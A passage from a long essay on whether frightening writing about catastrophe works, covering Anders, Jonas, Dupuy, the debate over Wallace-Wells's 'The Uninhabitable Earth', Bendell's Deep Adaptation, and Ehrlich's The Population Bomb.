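In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), the German philosopher Günther Anders argued that people could now make things whose effects they could not imagine. He thought people in earlier ages could always imagine more than they could do. By his estimate, a person can repent of one murder and perhaps imagine ten, but destroying a hundred thousand people "causes no difficulties whatsoever". The feelings that might stop a murderer don't grow with the number of victims, so the largest crimes meet the least resistance. Anders called people in this condition "inverted Utopians", in contrast to ordinary utopians, who can picture a world they can't build (quoted in the Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene*, 2024).

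Anders concluded that people have a duty to be afraid. He thought they feared the bomb far too little, although it was already a cliché in 1957 that everyone was living in fear of it. One reason was that people were used to a division of labour in which the bomb was left to politicians and generals. He told readers to force themselves to feel a fear as great as the danger, and elsewhere urged them to frighten their neighbours too. He wanted the fear to continue even after disarmament, because nobody can destroy the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons and he expected the danger to remain.

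Schell took up the same problem 25 years later in *The Fate of the Earth*. People usually describe events after they happen, but nobody would be left to describe extinction, so writers have to do it beforehand. They have to become "the historians of the future", a phrase quoted in Global Governance Forum's *The Fate of the Earth and Jonathan Schell as A Historian* (2022). Schell described burns, radiation and the loss of the ozone layer in detail. But he thought extinction also involves a loss that is much harder to see, which he called "the second death". A war that killed everybody would end billions of lives and also prevent all later generations from being born.

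In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. The second war kills only slightly more people, but survivors of the first could rebuild, and humanity might still have a very long history ahead. Anders had already noticed that extinction would prevent any human future, and he thought it would also destroy the past, since nobody would be left to remember anyone who had lived.

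One difficulty is that people who never exist can't miss anything. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, doubts that anyone can take a real personal interest in people who exist only as a possibility. He argues that our duty is to ourselves, because the future gives meaning to everything we do now. This will persuade many readers, since parents, scientists and builders all work for results that they won't live to see. But it changes Schell's argument by treating extinction as a loss to the living and giving the unborn no claim of their own.

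A more serious objection is that a vivid danger isn't necessarily a probable one. A good writer could make an alien invasion as easy to picture as a nuclear war. Anders wanted fear to match the size of the danger, and did not mention its probability. That omission mattered less for nuclear weapons, because they existed and the United States had already dropped two on cities. It matters more for superintelligence. The story of Sable helps readers picture how an AI system might kill everyone, but it gives them no evidence that this will happen.

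Anders argues in the first volume of his main work, which appeared in full English translation only in 2025, that nobody, whatever their rank, is immune to the gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. Dawsey (2026), writing for a socialist magazine in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, raises a political objection, asking what role is left for class conflict and the pursuit of profit if the fault lies in human nature. The point applies outside socialism too, since someone who profits from building a dangerous weapon may be able to picture the results and build it anyway. Frightening the public would then help only if the public had some power over that person.

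### Precaution

Hans Jonas, a friend of Anders from their student days, published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He thought technology had given people the power to do permanent harm in the distant future, but not the ability to foresee it. He therefore proposed a new moral law requiring people to act only in ways that allow genuine human life to continue. Bertrand Guillaume (2019) explains in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* that when forecasts conflict, Jonas wants us to listen to the one that warns of catastrophe. Jonas called this approach a "heuristics of fear". The idea is that fear can teach us how much a thing matters, which we often notice only when we might lose it.

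The usual way to compare two options is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. According to *Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005), Jonas thought this was irresponsible when humanity's survival is at stake. He thought we should instead look at the worst case and make sure it never happens. Suppose a new technology has a 999 in 1,000 chance of making everyone rich and a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. An economist might accept the gamble if the riches were great enough. Jonas would refuse however great they were, because he thought people may sometimes gamble with their own lives but never with the existence of humanity. He also thought it would be unjust to mock alarmists when a disaster fails to arrive, since their warning may have prevented it.

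Jonas's rule can support opposite conclusions when acting and not acting could both be catastrophic. Read and his colleagues reject geoengineering (large-scale technical intervention in the climate) as reckless, but they also expect climate change to bring down our civilisation. Someone else could accept that forecast, apply Jonas's rule and conclude that it would be reckless not to try geoengineering.

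The same thing happens with AI. When an interviewer asked J.D. Vance whether the US government could pause AI development if a system seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. If extinction is worse than subjection, the rule still favours a pause. But Jonas wanted to preserve *genuine* human life, and permanent subjection might not qualify, in which case the rule would forbid both pausing and continuing.

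Choosing between them requires asking how likely each disaster is, just as judging Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty requires weighing the risk of extinction against the risk of war. Jonas wanted to avoid such comparisons. His rule works best when caution means giving up only money or convenience, which is true in fewer cases than he hoped, though still in some important ones.

Jonas doubted that democracies would be cautious enough. He wrote that a benign tyranny might become necessary, and perhaps a "noble lie" to the public. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) defends him by reading these passages as warnings, meant to scare people into changing voluntarily before someone forces them to. This reading makes Jonas less authoritarian, but if it is right, he raised alarming possibilities partly for their effect on readers, which fits poorly with the demand that writers simply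 say what they believe.

### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

Dupuy accepts much of Jonas's ethics. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he says the main obstacle to action is that "we do not believe what we know", whereas supporters of precaution often blame scientific uncertainty. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible.

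Dupuy traces this disbelief to the way people think about time. They imagine the future as a branching tree, and a disaster that lies on only some of the branches doesn't seem real enough to fear. If they prevent the disaster, it still seems unreal, and the effort looks wasted. He proposes that people instead regard the future as fixed and as already affecting the present, a view he calls "projected time".

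Dupuy's model is French economic planning. The planners tried to describe a future that people would want and would find credible enough to act on. If they announced that a town would have 50,000 inhabitants in ten years, builders would put up houses, shops would open, people would move in, and the forecast would come true because people had believed it. Dupuy calls this a fixed point because people's actions produce what they expected.

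Enlightened doomsaying applies this method to a future that nobody wants. People treat the disaster as certain, so they take it seriously and act to stop it. But if they succeed, the disaster was never a fixed part of the future, which contradicts the belief that made them act. The French plan avoided this contradiction because believing in it helped to make it come true. An ordinary warning also avoids it, because it is only about what will happen if nobody acts, but Dupuy thinks that people don't find ordinary warnings credible.

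He answers by adding a condition, "barring an accident", to the idea that the image of disaster should lead people to prevent it. The accident has a very small probability, ε (epsilon). The future therefore contains the disaster with probability ε, which gives people something to fear, and their fear prevents it with probability 1 − ε. If ε were zero, the future would not contain the disaster, and people would have no reason to act.

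Nuclear deterrence works a bit like this. If leaders were certain that no missile could ever be launched, even by mistake, they would have little reason to be careful. Dupuy admits that in ordinary branching time his formula would be a tautology. He insists that in projected time the disaster and its absence aren't separate branches, and compares them to a quantum system in two states at once.

This may make the idea consistent, but it is much less clear that it would help anyone write a better warning. Dupuy's starting point was that people ignore disasters that seem merely possible, but readers who understand his answer learn that the disaster is a very unlikely accident, which sounds even easier to ignore. Readers who miss the condition may think the disaster is certain and give up. Dupuy and Grinbaum themselves say that most people who face a catastrophe are paralysed. They also cite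 the researcher David Fleming, who found that a community tends to recognise a risk only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. If Fleming is right, offering a credible remedy might do more to make people believe a warning than presenting the future as fixed.

### A few committed readers

Anders liked to retell the story of Noah, and Dupuy quotes one version. Nobody takes Noah's warnings seriously, so he dresses in mourning and goes into the city. When a crowd asks who has died, he says that they have. They ask when, and he says "Tomorrow". Most of them find this funny. That evening a carpenter offers to help build an ark, so that the prophecy may become false, and later a roofer joins them. A survey of the crowd would have shown almost no effect, even though Noah had found the people he needed.

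The same arithmetic can apply to a book. Suppose a million people read it and one in a thousand changes career to work on the danger. Those 1,000 new workers would transform a small field. A survey of 2,000 readers would include about two of them, and could easily show that the book had no effect on the average reader.

A book's effect also depends on who reads it. Anders wanted workers to refuse to make nuclear weapons, as some German workers had refused to make arms in 1917 and 1918. Few people have such jobs, but those who do could have a large effect. Others have put their hopes in political leaders. Global Governance Forum recounts what two prominent Russians said at a gathering for Schell in Moscow in the 1990s. When *The Fate of the Earth* came out, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee ordered a translation and printed 100 numbered, top-secret copies for senior political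 and military figures. The two men borrowed one and read it over a weekend at a dacha. They believed the book had changed many top policymakers' minds about the arms race.

If this is true, those 100 copies may have mattered more than most of the copies sold in the West. But the two men were praising Schell in front of him, a decade or so after the events. They could describe the book's effect on themselves, but it is harder to establish how far it changed Soviet leaders' minds, especially since those leaders also had strong economic reasons to end the arms race.

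The argument from a committed minority also gives defenders a convenient excuse whenever a survey finds no effect, since they can say that the readers who matter weren't in it. To make the claim testable, they would have to say in advance which people they expect a book to move, and then find out what those people did.

Averages can hide harm as well as good, because a few readers might despair or do something drastic without changing the average much. Even well-meaning readers may act in ways that the author would regret. Elon Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 and helped to found OpenAI the following year, with the stated aim of developing AI safely. Yudkowsky and Soares now want governments to stop companies like OpenAI from building the superintelligence that Bostrom warned about.

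## The charge that doom leaves readers paralysed

All the arguments for frightening readers depend on at least some of them acting on the danger. Many critics expect frightened readers to give up instead. In the 1980s people said this about warnings of nuclear war, but the fullest debate was over a magazine article about climate change.

New York magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", by the journalist David Wallace-Wells, on 9 July 2017. It opens with "It is, I promise, worse than you think" and then describes lethal heat, failed harvests, plagues thawing out of Arctic ice, suffocating smog and endless war. According to Sierra Club's *Fear Factor*, a defence written that week, the article had more than 2.5 million readers within days and became the most-read in the magazine's history. Wallace-Wells expanded it into a bestselling book, published in February 2019.

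Climate scientists attacked the article almost at once. Their two main complaints were that Wallace-Wells had got the science wrong or exaggerated it, and that he would demoralise his readers. People have often treated these complaints as one, but proving either does not prove the other, since an accurate article can demoralise readers and an inaccurate one can inspire them. The climatologist Michael Mann made both in a single sentence of his statement, which Common Dreams published as *Fear Won't Save Us* (2017). He wrote that there was no need to overstate the evidence, particularly when this fed "a paralyzing narrative of doom and hopelessness".

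### Errors and exaggerations

Mann disputed two claims in particular. One was Wallace-Wells's statement that new satellite data showed the globe warming since 1998 "more than twice as fast as scientists had thought". Mann said this was false. One satellite record had shown less warming than the others, and a correction had brought it into line.

Carl Mears, whose company produces that record, was a little kinder in Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on “The Uninhabitable Earth” gets wrong* (2017). More than a dozen researchers reviewed the article line by line for that piece. Mears said the sentence was true of his own data but misleading. The corrected trend was about 2.6 times the old one for a period starting in 1998, an unusually hot year, but only about 1.6 times for a period starting in 1999. Either way, scientists had corrected one temperature record,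 and the planet was warming about as fast as their models predicted.

Mann's other objection concerned methane. Arctic permafrost holds about twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, and Wallace-Wells wrote that all of it was "scheduled to be released", partly as methane, with 86 times the warming power of carbon dioxide. Mann replied that the science didn't support a "planet-melting methane bomb". ArcticToday's *Scientists challenge magazine story about ‘uninhabitable Earth’* cites a large 2015 study's estimate that only 5 to 15 per cent of the permafrost carbon would escape this century, mostly as carbon dioxide.

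The figure of 86 was misleading too. It compares equal weights of methane and carbon dioxide. Each molecule contains one carbon atom, but a carbon dioxide molecule weighs 2.75 times as much as a methane molecule, so for the same amount of thawed carbon the ratio is 86 ÷ 2.75, or about 31. Methane also turns into carbon dioxide fairly quickly, so even 31 describes only its early effect. In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) ruled out an imminent release big enough to seriously affect the global climate. No such release happened early in the present interglacial period or during the previous one, when the Arctic was warmer than it is now.

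Other scientists objected to the exaggeration more than to particular facts. The glaciologist Eric Steig tweeted that the article went "beyond worst possible case" and was just the kind of alarmism that people accuse climate scientists of. Richard Betts of Britain's Met Office called the heading "The end of food" hyperbole, because studies predict that some regions will lose harvests while others gain. He said the same of the claim that Bangladesh would be lost within the century. *The perils of maximal climate dystopia* (Crowder, 2017) added that bubonic plague, which Wallace-Wells feared might emerge from melting ice, already circulates in the American Southwest and responds to antibiotics.

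I would be possible to correct all of these and leave the biggest problem in place, which is that the article hardly mentions probabilities.

Wallace-Wells considered warming of 4, 6 and 8 degrees Celsius. The likely range for the end of the century was 2.6 to 4.8 degrees under the highest-emission scenario of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Much of the article therefore describes outcomes beyond what was likely even in the worst scenario. He said he wasn't making predictions, but he also called these scenarios "our schedule". When a reporter asked about the odds, he said this was a fair critique and agreed that 2.5 or 3 degrees looked most likely. He had included some probabilities in earlier drafts but removed them because he thought they were too speculative.

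The reviewers at Science Feedback gave the article a credibility score of −0.7, on a scale from −2 to 2. David Archer of the University of Chicago was more positive, listing several errors but not finding the overall argument wrong. Kevin Trenberth, a climate scientist, told The New Republic that parts of the article were "not alarmist enough" about how soon some effects could arrive. The magazine judged the scientific complaints to be "mostly quibbles", which is a fair description of many complaints about details but not of the complaint that the article left out the odds.

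The climate scientist Daniel Swain gave the best scientific reason for writing about bad outcomes, though he also criticised the article for leaving out likelihoods. He pointed out that the climate is more likely to turn out worse than expected than better. *Fear Factor* took this to mean that disaster is more probable than escape, which doesn't follow. If the best guess is 3 degrees of warming, 5 degrees can be more likely than 1 and still be unlikely.

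### What Wallace-Wells changed

Within a week the magazine published an annotated version with sources and interview extracts. In the introduction, Wallace-Wells (2017) acknowledged four corrections and adjustments, all of which he considered minor. One concerned the climatologist James Hansen, who had complained that the article wrongly said he no longer supported a carbon tax.

The book covers a wider range of outcomes, starting with 2 degrees of warming. Even at 2 degrees, Wallace-Wells reports, air pollution would kill 150 million more people than at 1.5 degrees. Knight (2019), in *David Wallace-Wells, The Uninhabitable Earth*, notes that Mann now praised Wallace-Wells's "due diligence" and appeared in the acknowledgements. Knight still found mistakes, especially with statistics. In one sentence Wallace-Wells confuses annual figures with totals, and the weight of carbon with that of carbon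 dioxide, which is 11/3 times as great. But Knight thought the overall impression was fair and that the book might even understate some risks.

Wallace-Wells did not soften the tone. The first line became "It is worse, much worse, than you think". Several reviewers collected by Book Marks complained that he offered few solutions, and one found it frustrating that he kept insisting on how bad things were while reassuring readers that there was still time. Rupert Read and his colleagues, by contrast, thought he reassured readers too much.

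### Whether the article would stop people acting

Jennifer Francis, an atmospheric scientist at Rutgers, based her objection on her own public talks. She told The New Republic that doomsday stories depress audiences so much that they "shut down and stop listening", and that without hope there would be no action. Mann worried that readers would come to see the problem as unsolvable, a mistake they could make while still paying attention. Bailey's *Apocalypse Abuse and 'Climate Doomism'* (2017) describes a third reaction that scientists feared, in which people decide they may as well enjoy the time they have left.

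Wallace-Wells replied that complacency was "a far, far bigger problem than widespread fatalism", and that he didn't know what being too scared would mean. He accepted the word "alarmist". The Independent's *Climate change doomsday warning of ‘rolling death smog’ and 'perpetual war' criticised* reports that when he interviewed Mann, he said that he did not think we were doomed and that terrifying possibilities matter because they "spur action". Mann agreed that society should take unlikely catastrophes into account. By 2019 Wallace-Wells was defending his work more on grounds of honesty. He told Bourke (2019), in *David Wallace-Wells*, that his main obligation had always been to tell the truth, though he also suspected that fear and optimism work together.

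He was probably right that complacent people outnumbered fatalists in 2017. But Mann and Francis worried that the article might turn complacent readers into fatalists, which would do nothing for the climate.

*Fear Factor* makes a more direct case that fear works. Campaigns against smoking and drunk driving have used it, and a study that Mann himself had cited referred to research in which people who feared climate change more also thought more carefully about their energy use. But *Fear Factor* also cites research on drunk driving that found frightening campaigns mostly fail unless they tell people what to do. By The New Republic's count, Wallace-Wells wrote about 6,000 words on worst cases and fewer than 1,000 on solutions, including the risky idea of blocking sunlight with sulphur dioxide. The evidence from health campaigns therefore supports articles that say more about what to do than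 his did.

Schmidt considered whether scientists should play down the worst cases to keep people motivated. That would make sense only if the truth demotivated people, and if the benefits outweighed the loss of trust when somebody noticed. He thought there was little evidence for this. He also doubted that anyone knew what effect their own communication would have. That doubt applies equally to Wallace-Wells's confidence that fear spurs action.

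### Why a warning can remove the reason to act

The general argument also applies to dangers other than climate change. A danger gives people a reason to act only if acting makes a difference. Suppose a reader thinks a disaster has a 40 per cent chance if nobody acts and a 20 per cent chance if people do, so that action would remove 20 percentage points of risk. If a book convinces her that the figures are 95 and 94 per cent, she will be much more frightened but have less reason to act, because action would remove only one point. If it convinces her instead that they are 95 and 40 per cent, action would remove 55 points, and she will have more reason to act than before.

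Authors who want readers to act have to raise their estimate of the risk if nothing is done by more than they raise their estimate of the risk if people act. Many doom books devote hundreds of pages to the first risk and a chapter or less to the second, which readers may then have to guess for themselves.

Readers who conclude that nothing can be done about climate change are mistaken. Damage grows with every fraction of a degree, so someone who thinks the world will miss a target of 2 degrees still has good reason to try to keep warming below 2.5. Wallace-Wells has said much the same. Despair is harder to refute when the danger either kills everyone or doesn't, because there is no partial success to aim for.

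### Wallace-Wells's later forecasts

Wallace-Wells's own view became less bleak. Around the time of the Madrid climate conference in December 2019, he wrote in *Climate change ‘alarmist’ says new data shows things are not quite as bad* that both the best and the worst futures now seemed less likely. In Fresh Air's *A new climate reality is taking shape as renewables become widespread* (2022), he gave three reasons for the improved outlook. Energy modellers had dropped their assumption that the world would burn about five times as much coal in 2100 as in 2000, which one expert told him accounted for about half of the improvement. The price of solar power had also fallen by 85 to 90 per cent since 2010, and governments had begun to take the problem more seriously.

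In WBUR's *Journalist David Wallace-Wells on climate change and climate hope* (2022), Wallace-Wells said that scientists who once expected 4 or 5 degrees of warming now expected 2 or 3, so the forecast had roughly halved in about five years. This overstates the change, because in July 2017 he had already agreed that 2.5 or 3 degrees looked most likely. The middle of the range had moved much less than the top, and he had set most of his article at the top.

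He still called himself an alarmist, and he expected a world that was "post normal, post safe, and yet sub-apocalyptic". Brett Hartl of the Center for Biological Diversity objected to his treating 2 or 3 degrees of warming almost as a given, when each further degree means devastating suffering for billions of people. Current Affairs' *‘Climate Optimism’ Is Dangerous and Irrational* (2023) complains that some people have taken the improved forecasts as a reason to dismiss anyone who wants drastic action. Good news can evidently make people passive too, if they conclude that the problem is solving itself.

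Wallace-Wells gave some of the credit for the improvement to protest. He had never heard of Greta Thunberg when he finished his manuscript in the autumn of 2018, but within a few years millions of young people had joined climate strikes. They did so during a period full of alarming climate news, which counts against the claim that alarm generally paralyses the public, though it doesn't show that his readers took part.

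### Doom as a form of delay

Mann developed his side of the argument in *The New Climate War* (2021). Its main claim, as summarised in Pirani's *Strategies for New Climate War* (2021), is that fossil fuel companies and their allies can no longer credibly deny climate change, so they have turned to "deception, distraction and delay". Mann thinks doomism helps them, because people who believe it is too late won't demand a change of policy. According to Shelf Awareness' *The Truth Is Bad Enough* (2021), he wrote that doomism "arguably poses a greater threat to climate action than outright denial", and he named *The Uninhabitable Earth* as a book that contributes to it. He had praised its author's diligence two years earlier.

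In *Action on climate change faces new threat*, an extract from their 2025 book, Mann and the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez argue that doom-mongering helps polluters in two ways, by persuading potential activists that the cause is hopeless and by setting activists against scientists. They describe self-declared "doomers" on Twitter who call Mann and his colleague Katharine Hayhoe "hopium addicts", and they say that bots and trolls have encouraged the quarrel.

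Despair plausibly suits oil companies, but that doesn't show that they cause much of it, or that a gloomy forecast is false. Mann and Hotez also stretch the word "doomism" by using "soft doomism" for the view that cutting emissions won't be enough to prevent catastrophic warming. They apply it to Hansen, who thinks the world will pass 1.5 degrees of warming whatever happens and wants research into cooling the planet artificially. His remedy may be dangerous, but he isn't telling people to give up. Mann and Hotez replied that rapid cuts could still keep warming below 1.5 degrees, but in late 2025 the UN Environment Programme said that the world would very likely pass that mark within a decade.

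The same problem arises with Extinction Rebellion, a British protest movement. Another End of the World's *I Read Michael Mann’s The New Climate War So You Don’t* (2021), a hostile review, reports that Mann classed the movement, apparently all of it, as soft doomism. London police arrested more than 1,000 of its supporters in April 2019, so doom had not stopped them from acting. Mann's own language may also add to the division he complains about. Hulme (2021), in *The Manichean Mann*, lists wars, battles, attacks and enemies among the book's many metaphors.

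### Ritchie's case for hope

Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist at Our World in Data, makes a less combative version of the argument in *Not the End of the World* (2024). She recalls feeling helpless as an environmental science student, convinced that everything was getting worse. The Swedish physician Hans Rosling changed her mind with long-run statistics showing that child deaths and extreme poverty had fallen greatly. She then looked for similar trends in environmental data.

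Ritchie objects to doomsday messages because they are often untrue, because each failed prediction makes scientists look foolish, and because they leave people feeling that there is no point in trying. She thinks doom and denial lead to the same inaction. Her optimism is conditional, and she doesn't claim that things will turn out well by themselves. She sees progress so far as evidence of what people can do if they keep working at it. For example, emissions per person have already peaked worldwide, and several rich countries have cut their emissions while their economies grew.

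This is a good answer to someone who thinks that nothing works. In the earlier example, Ritchie would be trying to lower the reader's second number, the risk that remains if people act. But some of her success stories began with alarm. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer after scientists had warned of skin cancer and discovered a hole over Antarctica. These frightening warnings came with a specific remedy. Her own experience is also mixed. She was worried enough to study the subject before she despaired of it, and statistics on progress might have meant little to someone who had never worried.

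### Deep Adaptation

Jem Bendell has a harder time answering the charge of doomism than most authors, who can reply that they never said the situation was hopeless. In *Deep Adaptation* (2018), Bendell, then a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, wrote that climate change had made a near-term collapse of society inevitable. He thought catastrophe probable and human extinction possible. An academic journal asked for major changes to the paper, and one of its reviewers wondered whether it was responsible to present such a future as inevitable. Bendell published it through his university instead, and people downloaded it hundreds of thousands of times.

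He asked readers to consider what they most wanted to keep, what they should give up to avoid making matters worse, and which older ways of living they could bring back. He had given up on preventing collapse but still thought people could make it less terrible.

Mann told the BBC that Bendell's paper was "pseudo-scientific nonsense". Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt, who were active in the climate movement, published a detailed critique on openDemocracy in 2020. They argued that Bendell relied on outlying claims about Arctic methane and runaway warming, and that mainstream research does not show collapse to be inevitable. Climate science alone could hardly show that it is, since collapse also depends on how a society's people and government respond. McIntosh argued in *Denial and Alarmism in the Near-Term Extinction and Collapse Debate* (2020) that alarmism can itself be a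 form of denial. Bendell revised the paper but kept his conclusion.

Vice reported in 2019 that the paper was so depressing it was sending people to therapy, and a year later the BBC described followers preparing for society to collapse. Other readers became activists. Extinction Rebellion included an essay by Bendell in its 2019 handbook, and he has said that expecting collapse led many people into activism. The paper may well have brought in recruits, but it can't have created the movement, whose founders had begun organising it a couple of months before the paper appeared.

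These accounts show that both reactions happen, but not which is more common, because therapists meet the readers who despair and protest groups meet the ones who join. It is also unclear how many of the activists believed Bendell's main claim. Extinction Rebellion demanded that Britain cut its net emissions to zero by 2025, which makes most sense if there is still a great deal to save. Perhaps the people who joined took "inevitable" to mean "very likely unless we act", while those who gave up took it literally. If so, the reactions of Bendell's readers would support Mann's argument, even though some of them protested. But some may have accepted that collapse was coming and protested anyway, to reduce the suffering or because it seemed right.

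### What would have to be true

Wallace-Wells's defenders mostly compare his article with no article, while his critics mostly compare it with a more hopeful one. Both could be right, because a bleak article might move people more than no article but less than one that also explained what would help.

A randomised experiment could separate these claims by having people read a bleak account of a danger, an equally accurate account that includes credible remedies, or something unrelated. If doom paralyses people, those who read the bleak account should do less about the danger than those who read something unrelated. If it is merely a poor way to persuade them, they should do less than those who read about remedies. Mann's explanation also requires the bleak account to weaken people's belief that action can work. If they do less even though that belief is not weakened, Francis's explanation,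 that people shut down because the subject is painful, would fit better. The difference would have to appear in what people do as well as what they say, and outlast their mood on finishing the text. If readers of the bleak account became more frightened and less hopeful but still did more than both other groups, the charge would be wrong.

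## The charge that doom books are false alarms

Climate despair is a response to a real problem, but other critics say that doom books often warn of disasters that were never going to happen, and that believing the warnings does harm. They usually cite *The Population Bomb*, whose main prediction failed, and *The Limits to Growth*. *The Limits to Growth* is a less clear example, because it never made some of the failed predictions that people hold against it.

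### What the Ehrlichs predicted

Paul and Anne Ehrlich wrote *The Population Bomb* in the months after a visit to Delhi in 1966, according to the geographer Danny Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) in Nature. World population was growing by about 2 per cent a year, fast enough to double in 35 years, and they did not believe that farmers could keep up. Paul Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. He also wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, if ever. On television in 1970, he said the planet's capacity to sustain humanity would break down in about 15 years, according to Defant's *A Skeptic’s Guide to Environmental Alarmism* (2026).

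Many serious people shared the fear. The agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul published *Famine—1975!* a year before the Ehrlichs' book. They thought nothing could prevent mass starvation, and countries sending food aid should let some nations, including India, "be ignored and left to their fate". Ehrlich praised their book and supported the idea.

Famines killed people in the 1970s in several countries, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia. The total was probably a few million, around a hundredth of the forecast, and war or government policy played a large part in the worst cases. Meanwhile, governments and research institutes were supplying poor countries with high-yield wheat and rice, pesticides and machinery, an effort now called the Green Revolution. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. The Paddocks had advised the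 United States to refuse grain to India, which was soon able to feed itself. World population has more than doubled since 1968, to 8.3 billion, yet the share of people in developing countries who are undernourished fell from about a third in 1970 to about an eighth in 2015.

The book sold about two million copies, and its publisher reprinted it more than 20 times. After an hour-long interview with Johnny Carson, Ehrlich returned to the *Tonight Show* dozens of times, according to Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died*.

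Critics also cite Ehrlich's prediction that England "will not exist in the year 2000". *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026) attributes it to his book, but it seems to come from a talk he gave in London in 1971, where he offered it as an even-money bet. It was still a bad forecast, but a much less embarrassing one than the famine he had presented as unavoidable.

Ehrlich continued to defend the book. In 2009 he said it had been "way too optimistic", and in a 2015 documentary he said that his language would be "even more apocalyptic" if he wrote it again. By then he also had climate change and toxic pollution in mind. Those dangers are real, but his forecast of famine in the 1970s was still wrong.

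Paul Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, and assessments of his work varied a lot. Stanford University listed his many prizes and said *The Population Bomb* "predicted dire consequences", without saying whether they happened. Kovarik, who studies communication and environmental history, called the warnings overstated but plausible at the time. He noted that Norman Borlaug, who won the 1970 Nobel Peace Prize for his part in the Green Revolution, also thought better crops had only bought time. Defant was struck by the lack of any apology.

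Dorling went further and argued that Ehrlich had been wrong to focus on population at all. Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren had summed up their view in the equation I = P × A × T, where I is harm to the environment, P is population, A is consumption per person and T is the harm done by each unit of consumption. Dorling pointed out that A is total consumption C divided by P, so population cancels out of the equation, leaving I = P × (C/P) × T = C × T.

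The algebra is right, but it doesn't show that population is irrelevant. If twice as many people live the same way, total consumption doubles, and so does the harm. Dorling could more easily defend the claim that Ehrlich paid too little attention to how much rich people consume.

### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon believed that people would always find new supplies of a scarce material, or a substitute for it. In 1980 he and Ehrlich made a public bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and nominally bought $200 worth of each. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after correcting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich would pay it.

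In 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The metals had lost about 58 per cent of their real value in a decade when world population grew by more than 800 million.

Simon was also lucky with his timing. Metals were expensive in 1980 after the commodity boom of the 1970s. A deep recession followed, and in 1985 the international cartel that had been holding up the price of tin collapsed. If the two men had made the same bet in 2001, Ehrlich would have won easily. Copper rose from about $1,600 a tonne that year to about $8,800 in 2011, and tin rose nearly sixfold. Over ten years, prices depend mostly on booms and recessions, so one bet is weak evidence of whether the world is running out of anything, and even weaker evidence about famine.

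In the 1990s Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another bet, on 15 trends such as global temperature and the amount of farmland per person. Simon refused, saying he would bet only on direct measures of human welfare. Ehrlich and Schneider were arguing about the state of the planet, while Simon was arguing about how well people live. The state of the planet can get worse for a long time while most people's lives get better, and this is roughly what has happened since 1968.

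### Forced birth control in India and China

Dorling writes that the Ehrlichs' work on population "encouraged mass sterilization programmes in India" and China's one-child policy, but he gives no evidence. If he is right, *The Population Bomb* may have done more harm than any other doom book.

The Ehrlichs approved of compulsion. In 1967 an Indian minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, suggested sterilising every man with three or more children. *The Population Bomb* argues that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and sent helicopters, vehicles and doctors to help. Ehrlich called this "coercion in a good cause".

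But the proposal came from Chandrasekhar, before the book existed. India had started a national family planning programme in 1952, and by the mid-1960s officials were setting targets and paying people to be sterilised. President Lyndon Johnson was already releasing American food aid a little at a time, partly to make India take birth control more seriously. In *Fatal Misconception* (2008), the historian Matthew Connelly traces the movement to a network of foundations, UN agencies, aid officials and Indian planners that had formed over the previous two decades. The worst abuses came during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi ruled by decree. Officials sterilised more than 8 million people in a single year, many of them under threat of losing wages or housing.

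All this would probably have happened without the Ehrlichs. Their book may have made Americans more willing to pay for such programmes and less willing to object to them, but any such effect is hard to measure.

The link between the Ehrlichs and China is even weaker. The government began a campaign for later marriages and smaller families in the early 1970s, and the average number of births per woman fell from nearly six in 1970 to under three by 1979. The sociologists Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Cai Yong have shown that this campaign already used much of the coercion that later made the one-child policy notorious.

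The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh connects China's one-child policy to a different doom book, *The Limits to Growth*. In *Just One Child* (2008) she describes how Song Jian, a missile scientist, came across European research that treated population as an engineering problem, in the style of that book. His group calculated that China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080 if women went on having three children each. Greenhalgh argues that these figures helped to persuade leaders to set the limit at one child. Other scholars think the leaders had their own economic reasons and would have chosen a strict limit anyway. *The Limits to Growth* assumed two children per family in its stable future, so Song took the method much further than the book did.

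### How *The Limits to Growth* worked

World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, represents the world as five linked parts: population, industry, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. It does not represent individual countries or prices. The program starts in 1900, calculates how much each quantity changes over a short interval, updates them all, and repeats this until it reaches 2100.

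In the model, industry grows at first because factories produce the equipment for more factories. But industry uses up a fixed stock of resources, which the modellers set at 250 years' supply at the 1970 rate of use. As the stock shrinks, extraction gets harder and takes a larger share of the world's industrial capital: 5 per cent while more than 60 per cent of the stock remains, 10 per cent when half remains, and 50 per cent when 30 per cent remains. Soon too little capital is left to replace worn-out factories. Industry shrinks, farms lose their fertiliser and machinery, food runs short and death rates rise.

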